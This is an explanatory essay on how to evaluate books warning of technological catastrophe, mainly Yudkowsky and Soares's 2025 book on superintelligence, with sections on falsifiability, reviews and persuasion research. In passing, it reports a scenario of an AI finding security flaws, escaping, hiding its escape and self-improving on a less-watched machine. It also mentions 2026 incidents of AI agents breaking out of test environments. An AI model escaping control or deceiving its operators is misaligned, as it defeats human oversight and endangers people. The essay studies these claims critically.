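# How to judge books that warn of technological catastrophe

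## What a doomsday book claims, and what science asks of a claim

A doomsday book is a non-fiction book whose main claim is that a technology, or technical growth in general, threatens civilisation or human survival. Such books have covered nuclear weapons, population growth, microscopic self-copying machines and the failure of computers at the turn of the millennium. Many warn of an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Because the catastrophe has not happened when the book appears, critics often dismiss the book as speculation rather than science. Whether that is fair depends on which of the book's statements the critic means and on what science requires.

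The most prominent recent example is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published on 16 September 2025. It is about superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. They explain that engineers build a modern AI system by training a network of hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, rather than writing it line by line, and that nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will do. They argue that training rewards competence, and systems that pursue goals are more competent, so training tends to produce goal-seeking. Developers have no method for choosing which goals result, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it extremely unlikely that human welfare will be among them. A superintelligence with other goals would still compete with people for the resources they live on, and it would win, as the program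 Stockfish beats human chess players. Their central conclusion, which Lawfare quotes, is that if anyone builds such a system with anything like today's techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They propose a worldwide halt.

### Five kinds of statement

A doomsday book mixes reported facts, causal theories, scenarios, forecasts and policy demands, and a reader cannot judge them all by the same standard.

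A reported fact concerns something that has already happened. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that in 2023 hundreds of AI scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A fact-checker would test this claim by reading the letter and checking whether its text and signatures match the description. The letter is good evidence that these scientists were worried, but a reader still has to ask how good their reasons were.

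A causal theory states how one thing brings about another. The main one in the 2025 book is that training systems to be competent gives them goals of their own, which differ from the ones their makers intended. Together, the book's causal theories form its mechanism, the chain of causes that would lead to the catastrophe. Each theory needs to be stated separately and has to fit what people already observe, preferably better than a rival explanation does. It should also have consequences short of the disaster itself.

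Scenarios face a lower standard, because a scenario is a story of how events could unfold, not necessarily how they are likely to. On its UK page for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Penguin promises "one possible extinction scenario". To be possible, the story must be consistent and must not break any known law of nature. Readers should not fault it if its details fail to come true, or treat those details as evidence that extinction is likely.

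The sentence about everyone on Earth is a forecast, which states what will happen, or how likely it is, by some date or under some condition. To score a forecast, people need an outcome nobody can dispute afterwards, a clear date or condition, and some indication of how sure the forecaster is. Universal death is a clear outcome, but the condition is less clear. If a harmless superintelligence appeared, a defender could say that its design was not "anything remotely like current techniques". The forecast also has no date. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish "hard calls" from "easy calls", and consider the exact route to extinction hard to predict and the ending much easier.

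They demand an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence, possibly with an exception for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. No amount of evidence about machines can justify this demand by itself. It also requires a judgement about which sacrifices are worth making for which benefits, and some reason to think that a halt would work without too great a sacrifice.

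Sorting the claims takes effort because authors do not put the five kinds in separate chapters. The 2025 book has three parts, as Astral Codex Ten notes in a review, and the first, which gives the basic case for danger, already mixes facts, theory and forecast. Readers can then take evidence for one kind of claim as evidence for another. A well-documented incident with a chatbot can make the forecast seem well documented too. The mixing can also hurt the author's case, as when a critic finds a silly detail in the scenario and thinks he has refuted the theory.

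### Falsifiability and its limits

Karl Popper gave the best-known account of what makes a claim scientific. The claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would count against it. In a lecture on his own work, published in *Science*, Popper (1962) traced the idea to Vienna in 1919, where admirers of Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler saw their theories confirmed wherever they looked. He asked his audience to imagine one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. A Freudian can explain the first man's act by repression and the second's by sublimation. An Adlerian can explain both by feelings of inferiority, since each man needed to prove something to himself. Popper could not think of any human behaviour that either theory was unable to explain, and he came to see this apparent strength as a weakness.

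Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that light passing near the sun bends by an amount that astronomers could measure during an eclipse. If Arthur Eddington's expedition of 1919 had found no such bending, the theory would have been refuted. Popper concluded that "the more a theory forbids, the better it is". He also described how people rescue a failed theory by reinterpreting the theory or the evidence until the two agree again. To guard against this, he proposed settling beforehand which observations would refute the theory. A reader can ask any doomsday author what they would expect to see if they were wrong, and where they wrote it down.

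Popper thought an unfalsifiable idea could still be true or valuable. He believed that nearly all scientific theories grew out of myths, and that Freud and Adler had probably seen some things correctly.

Most philosophers now agree that falsifiability does not work as the single test of science, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem*. *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (Laudan, 1983) objects that the test lets in almost anybody. Flat-earthers, astrologers and "the-world-is-about-to-enders" all pass if they name some observation that would change their minds. For example, a preacher's prediction that the world will end next Tuesday is falsifiable. If the world is still here on Wednesday, the prediction has been proved false, which shows that it met the standard.

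The test also leaves respectable claims in doubt. One of Laudan's examples is "there are atoms", which a failed search does not refute because the next search might succeed. The same is true of "there is some way in which a machine could kill everyone". A scientist who proposes a conjecture before anyone knows how to test it can also still be doing science. More generally, knowing that a claim can be tested is not enough to tell whether it deserves belief. Laudan wanted to drop the word "unscientific" and ask instead what makes a belief well founded.

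Pigliucci disputes that Laudan disposed of the problem of separating science from pseudoscience, and Bárdos and Tuboly survey newer definitions of pseudoscience that combine several criteria. Boudry also disagrees with Laudan's conclusion, but in *Loki's Wager and Laudan's Error* he sees a growing consensus that no single test can separate the two. It is therefore weak praise to call a doomsday book falsifiable, and a critic who calls one unfalsifiable may be making a serious charge but has to explain what he means by it.

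### Prediction and prophecy

Popper's attack on historicism, the belief that history moves by its own laws towards a fixed end, bears more directly on books about the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts his view that historicism grew out of an old dream of prophecy, encouraged by early success in predicting eclipses. Popper contrasted prophecy with conditional prediction. A Mises Institute column explains that the scientific form is "if you want A, do B", which anyone can test by doing B and seeing whether A follows, whereas a prophet just announces that A will happen. Eclipse tables look like prophecy, but they rest on conditional laws and on a solar system that, unlike societies, keeps repeating itself and is disturbed very little from outside.

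New knowledge makes prediction even harder. Nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow, so nobody can predict the developments that depend on those discoveries. Popper limited this argument in a 1957 preface, quoted in Naimisha Forest's blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* The argument allows predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions, and it rules out forecasting history only so far as the growth of knowledge may influence it. The arrival of a new technology is about as clear a case of that influence as one could find.

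The main claim of the 2025 book is conditional, as the "If" at the start of its title shows, so Popper's objection to prophecy does not apply to it. The objection does apply to any claim that superintelligence is coming, or coming soon, and the urgency of the demand for a halt depends on such a claim. Lawfare reports two of the arguments for expecting superintelligence: companies could build AI systems that automate AI research, and nothing in physics requires silicon minds to stay inferior to biological ones. The physics argument is a good reason to think superintelligence is possible, but it does not help predict when superintelligence might arrive.

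Popper used the name "Oedipus effect" for the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts. An author who warns of disaster hopes the warning will be self-defeating, failing to come true because people acted on it. Yudkowsky and Soares's central forecast is conditional on someone building a superintelligence. If every government followed their advice and nobody ever built one, the forecast would be neither confirmed nor refuted. The only direct way to test it is to build a superintelligence and see whether the predicted disaster follows.

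### What "unfalsifiable" can mean

Critics use the word for three different situations.

The worst doomsday books make claims that no observation could count against. Popper made the same criticism of Freudian theory. A doomsday author invites it by treating both accidents and quiet years as evidence that catastrophe is coming. Such a claim fits any outcome, so readers can't use it to predict what will happen. Critics and defenders of the 2025 book disagree about whether it has this fault.

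Often, though, observations could count against the claim, but nobody can make them yet. Giordano Bruno speculated in the sixteenth century that other solar systems exist, and no instrument of his time could have found one or shown that there were none. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), a work on cosmological speculation, uses his idea to show how a claim's standing can change. The idea began as philosophical speculation and became scientific speculation once astronomers had the means to check it. It became ordinary astronomy after they found the first planets around other stars, a discovery published in 1992.

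Other claims are untestable in advance because only the disaster itself could settle them. The central forecast of Yudkowsky and Soares is one of these. It is falsifiable in Popper's sense, since it rules out a world where someone has built a superintelligence by present methods and people survive alongside it. But testing it would require someone to build such a superintelligence, and if the forecast is right, nobody would be left to record the result.

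A claim can be true even if no instrument exists to test it or the test would kill the observers, because these obstacles limit only what observers can learn. The planets Bruno described were in their orbits before anyone had a telescope to detect them. The denial of an untestable claim is also usually untestable. If "a superintelligence would kill everyone" has no safe and decisive test, neither does "a superintelligence would leave us alone," so a critic who counts this against the warning must also count it against the reassurance.

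People normally earn high confidence in a claim by exposing it to tests it could have failed. When the decisive test can't be run, confidence has to come from other evidence, perhaps from separate tests of each link in the mechanism, or from smaller events that the theory predicted and its rivals did not. It is easy to underestimate how much evidence is required. Suppose a reader initially gives the forecast a probability of 10 per cent, and the author wants to raise that to 95 per cent. By the ordinary rules of probability, she needs evidence that is 171 times as probable if the forecast is true as if it is false. Such evidence might exist, and she is entitled to ask the author for it.

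Yudkowsky and Soares state their case with almost no hedging. Astral Codex Ten explains that this is partly because their institute believes the public is tired of cautious messages and will respond to a clear one. That may be good publicity, but their case still needs just as much support. A critic who is 99 per cent sure that no harm will come needs the same kind of support.

### Speculation inside science

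Parts of a doomsday book may be speculation, and philosophers disagree about whether that is a fault. Peter Achinstein wrote a book on the question. *Speculation*, a review of it by Haufe (2019), reports that he identifies a speculation by two features: it contains assumptions for which there is no known evidence, and someone introduces it to explain, predict or organise phenomena. Schindler's review, also titled *Speculation*, lists the attitudes that Achinstein considers. Newton officially rejected speculation, William Whewell and Popper allowed it if the speculator then tested it, and Paul Feyerabend allowed it without limit. Achinstein rejects all of these positions. He objects that Newton speculated in spite of his own rule, and that the demand for tests doesn't specify when they have to happen. In Achinstein's view, the right standard varies with the speculator's aims and state of knowledge.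 Schindler finds this disappointingly vague, with some justice.

Achinstein is more helpful on how much evidence a claim needs before it stops being speculation. On a common view, any fact that raises the probability of a hypothesis is evidence for it. Achinstein also requires that, given the fact, an explanatory connection between the fact and the hypothesis be more likely than not. A report that a chatbot has threatened a user, for example, may raise the probability of the 2025 book's causal theory a little. On the common view, that is enough for the theory to no longer be speculation, but it falls far short of Achinstein's standard. Two reviewers can therefore agree about the evidence but disagree about whether to call the theory speculation. Schindler points out that, because Achinstein's definition depends on what a person knows, someone who has never encountered the evidence for man-made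 climate change would count as speculating about it. Before calling a book speculative, a critic should therefore check whether he has missed existing evidence for its claims.

In *Science & Speculation*, Currie (2021) distinguishes hypotheses by their purpose. Scientists propose some hypotheses to be believed, and readers should judge those on their evidence. They propose others because they may be productive: such a hypothesis may open a line of research, suggest an experiment, connect separate bodies of knowledge, or show that something is possible. For example, when an opponent insists that no series of small steps could have produced some organ, evolutionary biologists describe one that could have, and they need not believe it is the true one. Likewise, an extinction scenario can show a possible way to a reader who cannot imagine how software could hurt anybody.

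Currie thinks speculation goes wrong when its author presents it as if it rested on evidence, or misdescribes the evidence it has. It can also fail as speculation by repeating what people already believe. He cites a Smithsonian display of *Tyrannosaurus* fighting *Triceratops*, a scene popular with museums and painters. According to the philosopher Derek Turner, there is no evidence for it. The public may also mistake a conjecture for a finding, so Currie asks those who report scientific work to be clear.

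That last duty is especially important for a doomsday author, because his readers are mostly outsiders and he wants laws from them. At the least, he should say which passages are speculative, what they are meant to achieve, and roughly how later research could support or refute the conjecture. Penguin's phrase "one possible extinction scenario" largely meets this duty for the story in the 2025 book. The central forecast has no such label. Yudkowsky and Soares offer it as something to believe and act on, so it should be judged on its evidence, and a lack of evidence would be a real fault.

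## How reviewers and readers judge these books

In December 2025 The Guardian named *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* among the year's best science and nature books, and Anjana Ahuja called it "chillingly plausible" in that list. Three months earlier, Jacob Aron had written in New Scientist that its argument was "fatally flawed". He came close to calling the book science fiction, saying that effort would be better spent on "problems of science fact" such as climate change.

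Reviewers disagree about these books partly because they use different standards. Some judge whether the evidence supports the book's claims. Others judge whether the subject deserves attention, or whether the authors seem sensible. Only some of these standards have much to do with whether the warning is true.

### Evidence, premises and confidence

Adam Becker reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for The Atlantic in *The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying* (2025). He considers them sincere but "just wrong", and his main complaint is that they offer no scientific case based on evidence. Karpf, in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, introduces a conversation with Becker by saying that the book deserved such a review. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence, and that Yudkowsky and Soares supply thought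 experiments and "unexamined premises" instead.

The demand that extraordinary claims have extraordinary evidence is fair, but how much evidence is enough depends on how probable the reader thought the claim beforehand. A reader who starts at a credence of 10 per cent needs evidence that multiplies the odds by 171 to reach 95 per cent, a factor statisticians call the likelihood ratio. A reader who starts at 1 per cent needs a ratio of 1,881, and one who starts at 50 per cent needs only 19. Two people can therefore agree about how strong the evidence is and still disagree about whether it is enough. A reviewer who calls a claim extraordinary should say how improbable it seemed beforehand, and why.

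A reviewer should state a book's claim accurately. According to *Reason*, Yudkowsky and Soares believe that research will "inevitably" produce superintelligent machines. But *Publishers Weekly* reports that they think people can prevent this, and that they propose treaties and legal limits on linking processors together. The claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence is bold, but it needs less evidence than the claim that someone will build it and everyone will die.

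Clara Collier judges the book by a different standard in Asterisk's *More Was Possible*. She finds it less coherent than its authors' earlier writing, complains that it doesn't fully explain its premises, and accuses both men of failing to revise their beliefs. These objections are serious because nobody can check a step that has been left out, and people who never change their minds may be protecting their theory in the way Popper described. Still, if the earlier writing was more coherent, a better version of the argument may exist outside the book. Collier's complaint is enough for judging the book, but readers who want to judge the danger should look for that version.

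Other reviewers also wanted more of the reasoning. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds the argument vague and "completely abstract". The reviewer had looked forward to learning how current AI systems work, why more advanced ones could be dangerous and why present safety research is likely to fail. The Spectator Australia calls the argument urgent but not well developed. The Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), gives a much milder verdict than "wrong". A reader who accepts that the questions are unsettled has reason to doubt the book's near-certainty, but no reason yet to be nearly certain of the opposite.

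Reviewers can judge a book's confidence separately from the rest of its argument. A *Book Review* on the forum LessWrong accepts the book's central sentence but adds "probably" before "dies". This makes the claim much weaker. If "probably" means 60 per cent and the original sentence means 95 per cent, a reader who starts at 10 per cent needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 13.5 to accept the weaker claim, less than a tenth of the ratio needed for the original.

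Publishers Weekly calls the book a frightening warning but notes that it presents "precious few opposing viewpoints", although not all experts agree with it. A one-sided book can still be right, but its readers see evidence selected by an advocate and ought to discount it until they have read a good opponent. The remark about experts is of little use because it would be true whether 5 per cent or 95 per cent of them disagreed. Readers would learn more from knowing how many disagree, what they know about and which premise they reject.

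### Priorities, gut feeling and manners

Aron's advice to concentrate on climate change is about priorities. It may be good advice, but one danger does not make another less probable. Critics of AI warnings often argue from priorities too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the preoccupation with extinction, who asked at a conference in June 2023 how much attention such worries deserve. The paper sets out the popular objections as premises and conclusions and checks whether they hold, because they had appeared mainly in the press and hardly any scholars had developed them rigorously.

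Critics say that talk of extinction distracts the public from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants altogether, they showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. The experiments measured worry, so warnings of extinction may still draw money or political effort away from other problems.

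Steven Levy, writing in Wired, had a gut feeling that the scenarios were "too bizarre to be true", though he admitted that he could not be sure the authors were wrong. He was wise to admit this. Gut feeling is useful when a person has judged many similar cases and learned how they turned out, as an experienced nurse has with sick patients. Nobody has had that experience with superintelligence, so a gut feeling about it mostly reflects how unfamiliar the story is, and unfamiliar things have happened before.

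Reviewers also differ about which part is hard to believe. Levy finds the proposed remedies even less likely than extinction. Kirkus Reviews finds the argument about risk persuasive but lists the hope that world leaders could agree on the problem as one of the unrealistic elements. BJGP Life, a website for family doctors, says the message sounds melodramatic but finds the case "grimly persuasive". Doubts about whether the treaty could work should not make anyone think the threat is less likely.

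Judgements of style are even less informative about whether a book's argument is good. Transformer's *Book Review* calls the book a chore to read but says it should be a wake-up call. Aron found it extremely readable but wrong. Ian Leslie, in The Observer, had "a lot of fun" with it but remained unconvinced that extinction was likely.

Several reviews are largely about Yudkowsky and his admirers. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, accuses him of confusing an old obsession with death with a modern fear of a "techno-deity". The Spectator Australia dwells on his Harry Potter fan fiction and the notorious people it inspired, including an executive at Sam Bankman-Fried's failed cryptocurrency business. Stephen Marche, in The New York Times, compared the book to a Scientology manual. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?* (also the title of Grace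 Byron's review for The Washington Post) begins by likening the whole world of AI to an arcane religion. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, place the book closer to theology than science.

A reviewer who compares one of these books to religion may mean that its authors sound like preachers, which has no bearing on whether they are right. The reviewer may also mean that the authors would accept no observation as evidence against them, which is Popper's complaint and a more serious charge. The reviewer needs to make clear which is meant, and to support the serious charge with an example.

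The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* objects to this way of reviewing, arguing that when a book claims everyone will die, the only question that matters is whether it is correct. That is nearly right, but facts about an author do matter when readers cannot check his reasoning and must decide how far to trust him. Even then, his fan fiction would be irrelevant, while his past predictions would matter, and perhaps his financial interests.

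### Reviews over time

Nearly all of these reviews appeared between late August and early December 2025. Huntington (2026), which places superintelligence beside climate change and thermonuclear war as a threat of concern to family doctors, is in the July 2026 issue of *Family Medicine*, but the journal put it online on 19 February. All of the reviews therefore came out before the incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. The reviews cannot show whether those incidents changed reviewers' standards or only their verdicts.

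Reviewers' standards hardly changed over the months the reviews cover. In December Kraus asked which parts of the argument remained open, much as Collier had in September. Watkins's mockery in October resembled Marche's in August.

The incidents could change later verdicts even if critics' standards stay the same. Becker asked for evidence, and the behaviour of real systems is evidence of a kind, although it may support only one link in the mechanism. The forum reviewer who wanted more detail about existing AI would also have more to examine. But the incidents have no bearing on a critic's dislike of the book's tone or its author's followers. Anyone comparing an old review with a new one should first check whether events could meet the critic's standard.

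### Why critics answer "speculation"

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied the wider dispute by breaking spoken arguments about AI into their premises. They used nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast released between April 2018 and March 2026. The podcast consists of long interviews, many of them with AI researchers and executives. Two language models separately extracted each guest's conclusions and premises, and a third compared the results and produced a final version. The models labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal belief, a definition or an evaluation. They also added unstated premises that the speaker needed. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation.

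The researchers then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones by different speakers, which gave 9,182 pairs. In 82 per cent of them, the two conclusions were incompatible. Next they looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled everything else. About 40 per cent of these concerned causes, 26 per cent forecasts, 19 per cent current facts and 11 per cent values. Facts made up a larger share of the premises, at 39 per cent.

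Optimists and pessimists mostly agree about the present but disagree about what causes what and what will happen next, which partly explains why critics use the word "speculation". More facts about the present can settle such a dispute only if the two causal theories predict different facts. An author can therefore fill a chapter with true, well-documented incidents and still not meet Becker's demand.

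These percentages come from one podcast, and Koçak and colleagues did not judge whether any premise was true. They also classed disputes about what counts as good evidence with differences over values, so the figures cannot show how often "that isn't science" is a speaker's real objection.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, as the models reconstructed his argument, concludes that warnings of extinction by AI are unfounded speculation. He argues that they contain no testable hypothesis, which by his definition makes them religious speculation and not science, and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. He also argues that the warnings are contradictory, because the machine they describe is capable enough to destroy the world, yet so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule could send it off course.

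The first line of attack depends mostly on its definition, which Laudan's example of atoms shows is too strong. Even a reader who accepts the definition needs another premise to conclude that an untestable claim is unfounded, because a claim can have some support before anyone has found a decisive test for it. The charge of contradiction, which would be fatal if correct, fails because a machine can be very good at reaching a goal that isn't sensible. Stockfish, for example, wins at chess without evaluating whether chess is worth playing.

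Yudkowsky had also appeared on the podcast, and the study sets his argument beside Andreessen's. In Yudkowsky's scenario, developers train AI on computers connected to the internet, and a system that can find security flaws escapes, hides its escape, and improves itself on a less closely watched machine until it can kill everyone. The models treat this as a direct reply to the complaint that nothing in the warnings is testable. It is only a partial reply, since a story can be specific without being testable. Researchers can safely test whether a system finds security flaws or deceives its operators, but they cannot safely test the last step. Andreessen's complaint is therefore correct only if he means that last step.

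### What alarming messages do to readers

Readers' own reactions to a doomsday book can mislead them as much as a bad review can. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared people's opinions before and after a single reading session. They recruited English-speaking adults in the United States through the survey platform Prolific between January and May 2026. One group of 100 read the "Doomsday" packet, which contained extracts from three published articles about catastrophic risks from AI. The researchers kept the 97 who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly.

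These readers came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. Hou and colleagues express the strength of the evidence as a Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio for a whole set of data. It favoured a real shift over none by a factor of about 147,000 for the first change and 37 for the second. The evidence was inconclusive on whether readers changed their views about humans losing control of AI, the question closest to the 2025 book's argument. It favoured little or no change in their views on whether AI would replace human workers. The packet seems to have worsened people's general view of AI more clearly than it persuaded them of any particular danger.

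The questions on safety testing differed before and after the reading, so part of the change in opinion could come from the questions themselves. No group read the same facts in a calmer tone, so it is impossible to tell whether the facts or the alarm had the effect. A change of opinion is also not necessarily a bias, since people may have learned something if the articles were accurate.

In the main part of the experiment, the other 718 participants read neutral articles about AI that either did or did not describe the systems in human terms, such as "thinking". The wording made little or no difference to their opinions. Hou and colleagues suggest that content may matter more than language, at least over a single session.

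Alarm can also make some people more sceptical of a danger. *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, reports two experiments on climate change. The first measured how strongly 97 students believed that the world is basically just, then gave them an article about global warming. Half read a version that ended in catastrophe, and half read one with the same facts that ended in possible solutions. The catastrophic ending made strong believers in a just world more sceptical about global warming. Since both versions gave the same facts, the evidence can't explain the difference. The second experiment used a word exercise to prompt 45 volunteers to think of the world as just or unjust, then showed them frightening videos. Those prompted to think of a just world became more sceptical and less willing to change how they lived. Both samples were small, and the effect may not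 carry over unchanged to AI.

The two findings are relevant to a disagreement among people who worry about AI. Yudkowsky's institute expects blunt warnings to work best, but according to Astral Codex Ten, more moderate campaigners think a cautious tone keeps academics, companies and governments listening. Hou and colleagues' finding gives some support to blunt warnings, and Feinberg and Willer's gives some to a cautious tone. Each approach may work best with different readers.

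Another advantage of bad news is that people are more inclined to believe it. Benjamin Hilbig's *Sad, Thus True* (2009) showed this by giving people the same statistical information in negative or positive wording and asking them to judge whether it was true. This helps the author of a doomsday book, and it may also help the book's harshest critics, because their reviews are negative too. In Teresa Amabile's *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983), people who read extracts from real book reviews rated the negative reviewers as more intelligent and more expert than the positive ones, but less likeable. This held even when independent judges had rated the content of the positive review more highly.

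Frightened readers may give a warning too much credence, and readers who trust the world to be fair may give it too little. Both may be too impressed by a clever insult. These errors will not reliably cancel out, since they affect different people to different degrees. Readers can check whether wording is swaying them by restating the claim in opposite terms. A 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone is the same forecast as a 90 per cent chance that it does not, so a reader who finds one version much more believable is responding to the wording.

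## Separating the genre's conventions from its argument

Restating a forecast in opposite terms corrects for the wording of a single sentence. A book can also persuade readers through its title, its stories and its author's life, and doomsday books tend to do this in the same few ways. Scholars of rhetoric and religion have found similar patterns in much older warnings.

### Time, evil and authority

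In *Arguing the Apocalypse* (1994), Stephen O'Leary, a scholar of communication, studied why people find predictions of the end of the world persuasive. Earlier scholars had looked for a single cause, such as class conflict or mass psychological illness. Reilly (2001) explains in *The Long View*, a review of the book, that O'Leary saw no single cause but a strong similarity in how people argue for these predictions. Their arguments return to three topics: evil, time and authority. For the earliest Christians, the evil was the devil working through the Roman Empire, the time was very soon, and the authority was the word of the apostles.

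All three topics appear in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they aren't unique to warnings about machines. *Apocalyptic argumentation*, an article that applies O'Leary's topics to politics, finds them in the arguments of Donald Trump and ISIS. Almost any serious warning, including a flood warning on the radio, has to say what the danger is, when to expect it and why the listener should believe it.

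Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, describes a closer resemblance, but his main examples are hopeful books. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) names three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live in it. He finds all three in popular science books about robots and AI. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) concentrates on Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to copy their minds into machines and live forever. In an extract that ThePrint published from a later book, he argues that disaster films are not properly apocalyptic because nothing better follows the end. A book in which a machine kills everyone would likewise meet only part of his definition, because it lacks the new world.

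A claim isn't false just because it takes a religious form. Climate change is the clearest example. CDAMM's *Environmental Millenarianism*, an entry in a scholarly dictionary of apocalyptic movements, quotes a researcher who calls it "the most complex apocalyptic narrative". The same entry explains how carbon dioxide traps heat, a physical process that doesn't depend on how people describe it. Geraci thinks the theology in these books deserves attention "regardless of whether those theologies make accurate predictions".

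One podcast guest in the study by Koçak and colleagues explained the comparison to religion by saying that inventing mechanisms without evidence is an error that resembles religious belief. That charge would be just as serious without the comparison. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts a similar dispute about transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology. Geraci calls it religious because of its historical links to apocalyptic Christianity, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom replies that many of its members are scientific or philosophical experts. Neither point shows whether transhumanists' predictions are right.

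The history of religious prophecy offers a useful lesson about how authors treat critics and failure. William Miller, a farmer in upstate New York, calculated from the Bible that Christ would return around 1843, and his followers settled on 22 October 1844. Reilly credits them with making a clear argument and answering their critics in print. When the day passed, the core of the movement decided that the predicted event had taken place in heaven, which is the kind of rescue Popper complained about. Hal Lindsey, author of *The Late Great Planet Earth*, counted a biblical generation of about 40 years from the founding of Israel in 1948 and suggested 1988. He never answered his critics. Miller's movement lasted little more than a decade, but the revival that Lindsey belonged to was still active after 30 years, partly because his system was too tentative for events to refute it outright. An author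 who names a date and argues with critics may look more foolish afterwards, but he gives readers more with which to judge his argument.

### What the devices do

Lindsey's title describes the planet as already dead. Such an absolute title gives readers the conclusion before any reasons, and they may remember it after they have forgotten the reasons. The title of the 2025 book at least states a claim, so readers can look for its support, but the certainty of the wording adds nothing to that support.

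A countdown makes readers feel that they have no time to check a book's argument. It isn't evidence for that argument, but its date lets people score the forecast later. Yudkowsky and Soares demand an immediate halt but give no date, so readers feel the same pressure without being able to score the forecast that way.

The best-known opening fable is in Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), a book about pesticides. "A Fable for Tomorrow" describes a town in the heart of America where a blight kills livestock and people and the birds stop singing. Anthroposphere calls the fable "spare and unforgiving" and quotes its explanation: "The people had done it themselves." The fable makes readers feel a loss before they read any chemistry, but it is not evidence. Carson admitted that no single town had suffered all these misfortunes but said that each had happened somewhere. Readers can check that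 claim, and the case against pesticides rests on the chapters that follow.

Carson had many imitators. *Millennial Ecology*, a 1996 essay by M. Jimmie Killingsworth and Jacqueline Palmer, traces the apocalyptic story from her book to global warming. People who use such stories disagree about whether they work. Earth@Home, an educational website, calls them engaging, memorable and motivating. Discover's *Connect the Apocalypse* quotes the opposite view, that apocalyptic talk about climate "hasn't mobilized the world into action". Whether these stories motivate people matters to campaigners, but it isn't evidence for or against any warning.

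A parable makes a general point through an invented case. In one from Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gods compete by sponsoring species, and the god of the early humans announces that he is about to win. The others scoff that his creatures have no armour, claws or poison. Readers side with him and feel that the scoffers were blind because they already know how the contest ended. The evidence that intelligence brings power is human history, and it would be just as strong without the parable.

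The repentant insider is an author, or a witness in the book, who helped build the technology and now fears it. Readers trust insiders because they know the subject and seem to speak against their own interests. Tech Policy Press' *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* cites Elon Musk's description of AI as a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization", and says it is understandable that ordinary people worry when the technology's leaders talk this way. An insider's testimony is good evidence about things he has witnessed, such as a failed test or an ignored memo, but no insider has witnessed a superintelligence. His regret suggests that he is sincere, but if he still sells the technology, his warnings also advertise its power.

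Many authors offer a choice between salvation and ruin. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak, 2025) lists the portrayal of AI as a bringer of either utopia or dystopia among the narratives that shape public debate. This choice leaves out the outcomes in between, such as a technology that does serious but limited damage for decades. Optimists do much the same. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares essays that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published in autumn 2024, and finds that both present advanced AI as the next step in human history. Altman discusses the risks in one sentence, which he ends by arguing that "the upside is so tremendous" that people must find a way through. Readers who fault a doomsday book for offering only two futures should apply the same criticism to these essays.

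O'Leary's distinction between tragic and comic stories helps to explain why doomsday books usually end with a programme of action. In a tragedy the characters move towards a catastrophe they can't avoid, and in a comedy they see their mistake in time. A doomsday author needs tragedy to frighten readers and comedy to give them something to do. The closing programme comes as a relief to readers. The size of the remedy doesn't show the size of the danger, because an author who has overestimated the danger will overestimate the remedy too, but readers are tempted to infer one from the other. A frightening opening doesn't always lead to a drastic demand. Carson, for example, thought that modest controls, passed by ordinary democratic means, could repair the damage.

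### Why a detailed story convinces

Detailed scenarios persuade partly through a known error of judgement. A claim that two or more things are all true can never be more probable than any one of them. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this perhaps the most basic law of probability. They found that people judge a combination more probable than one of its parts when the combination looks more typical of what they expect.

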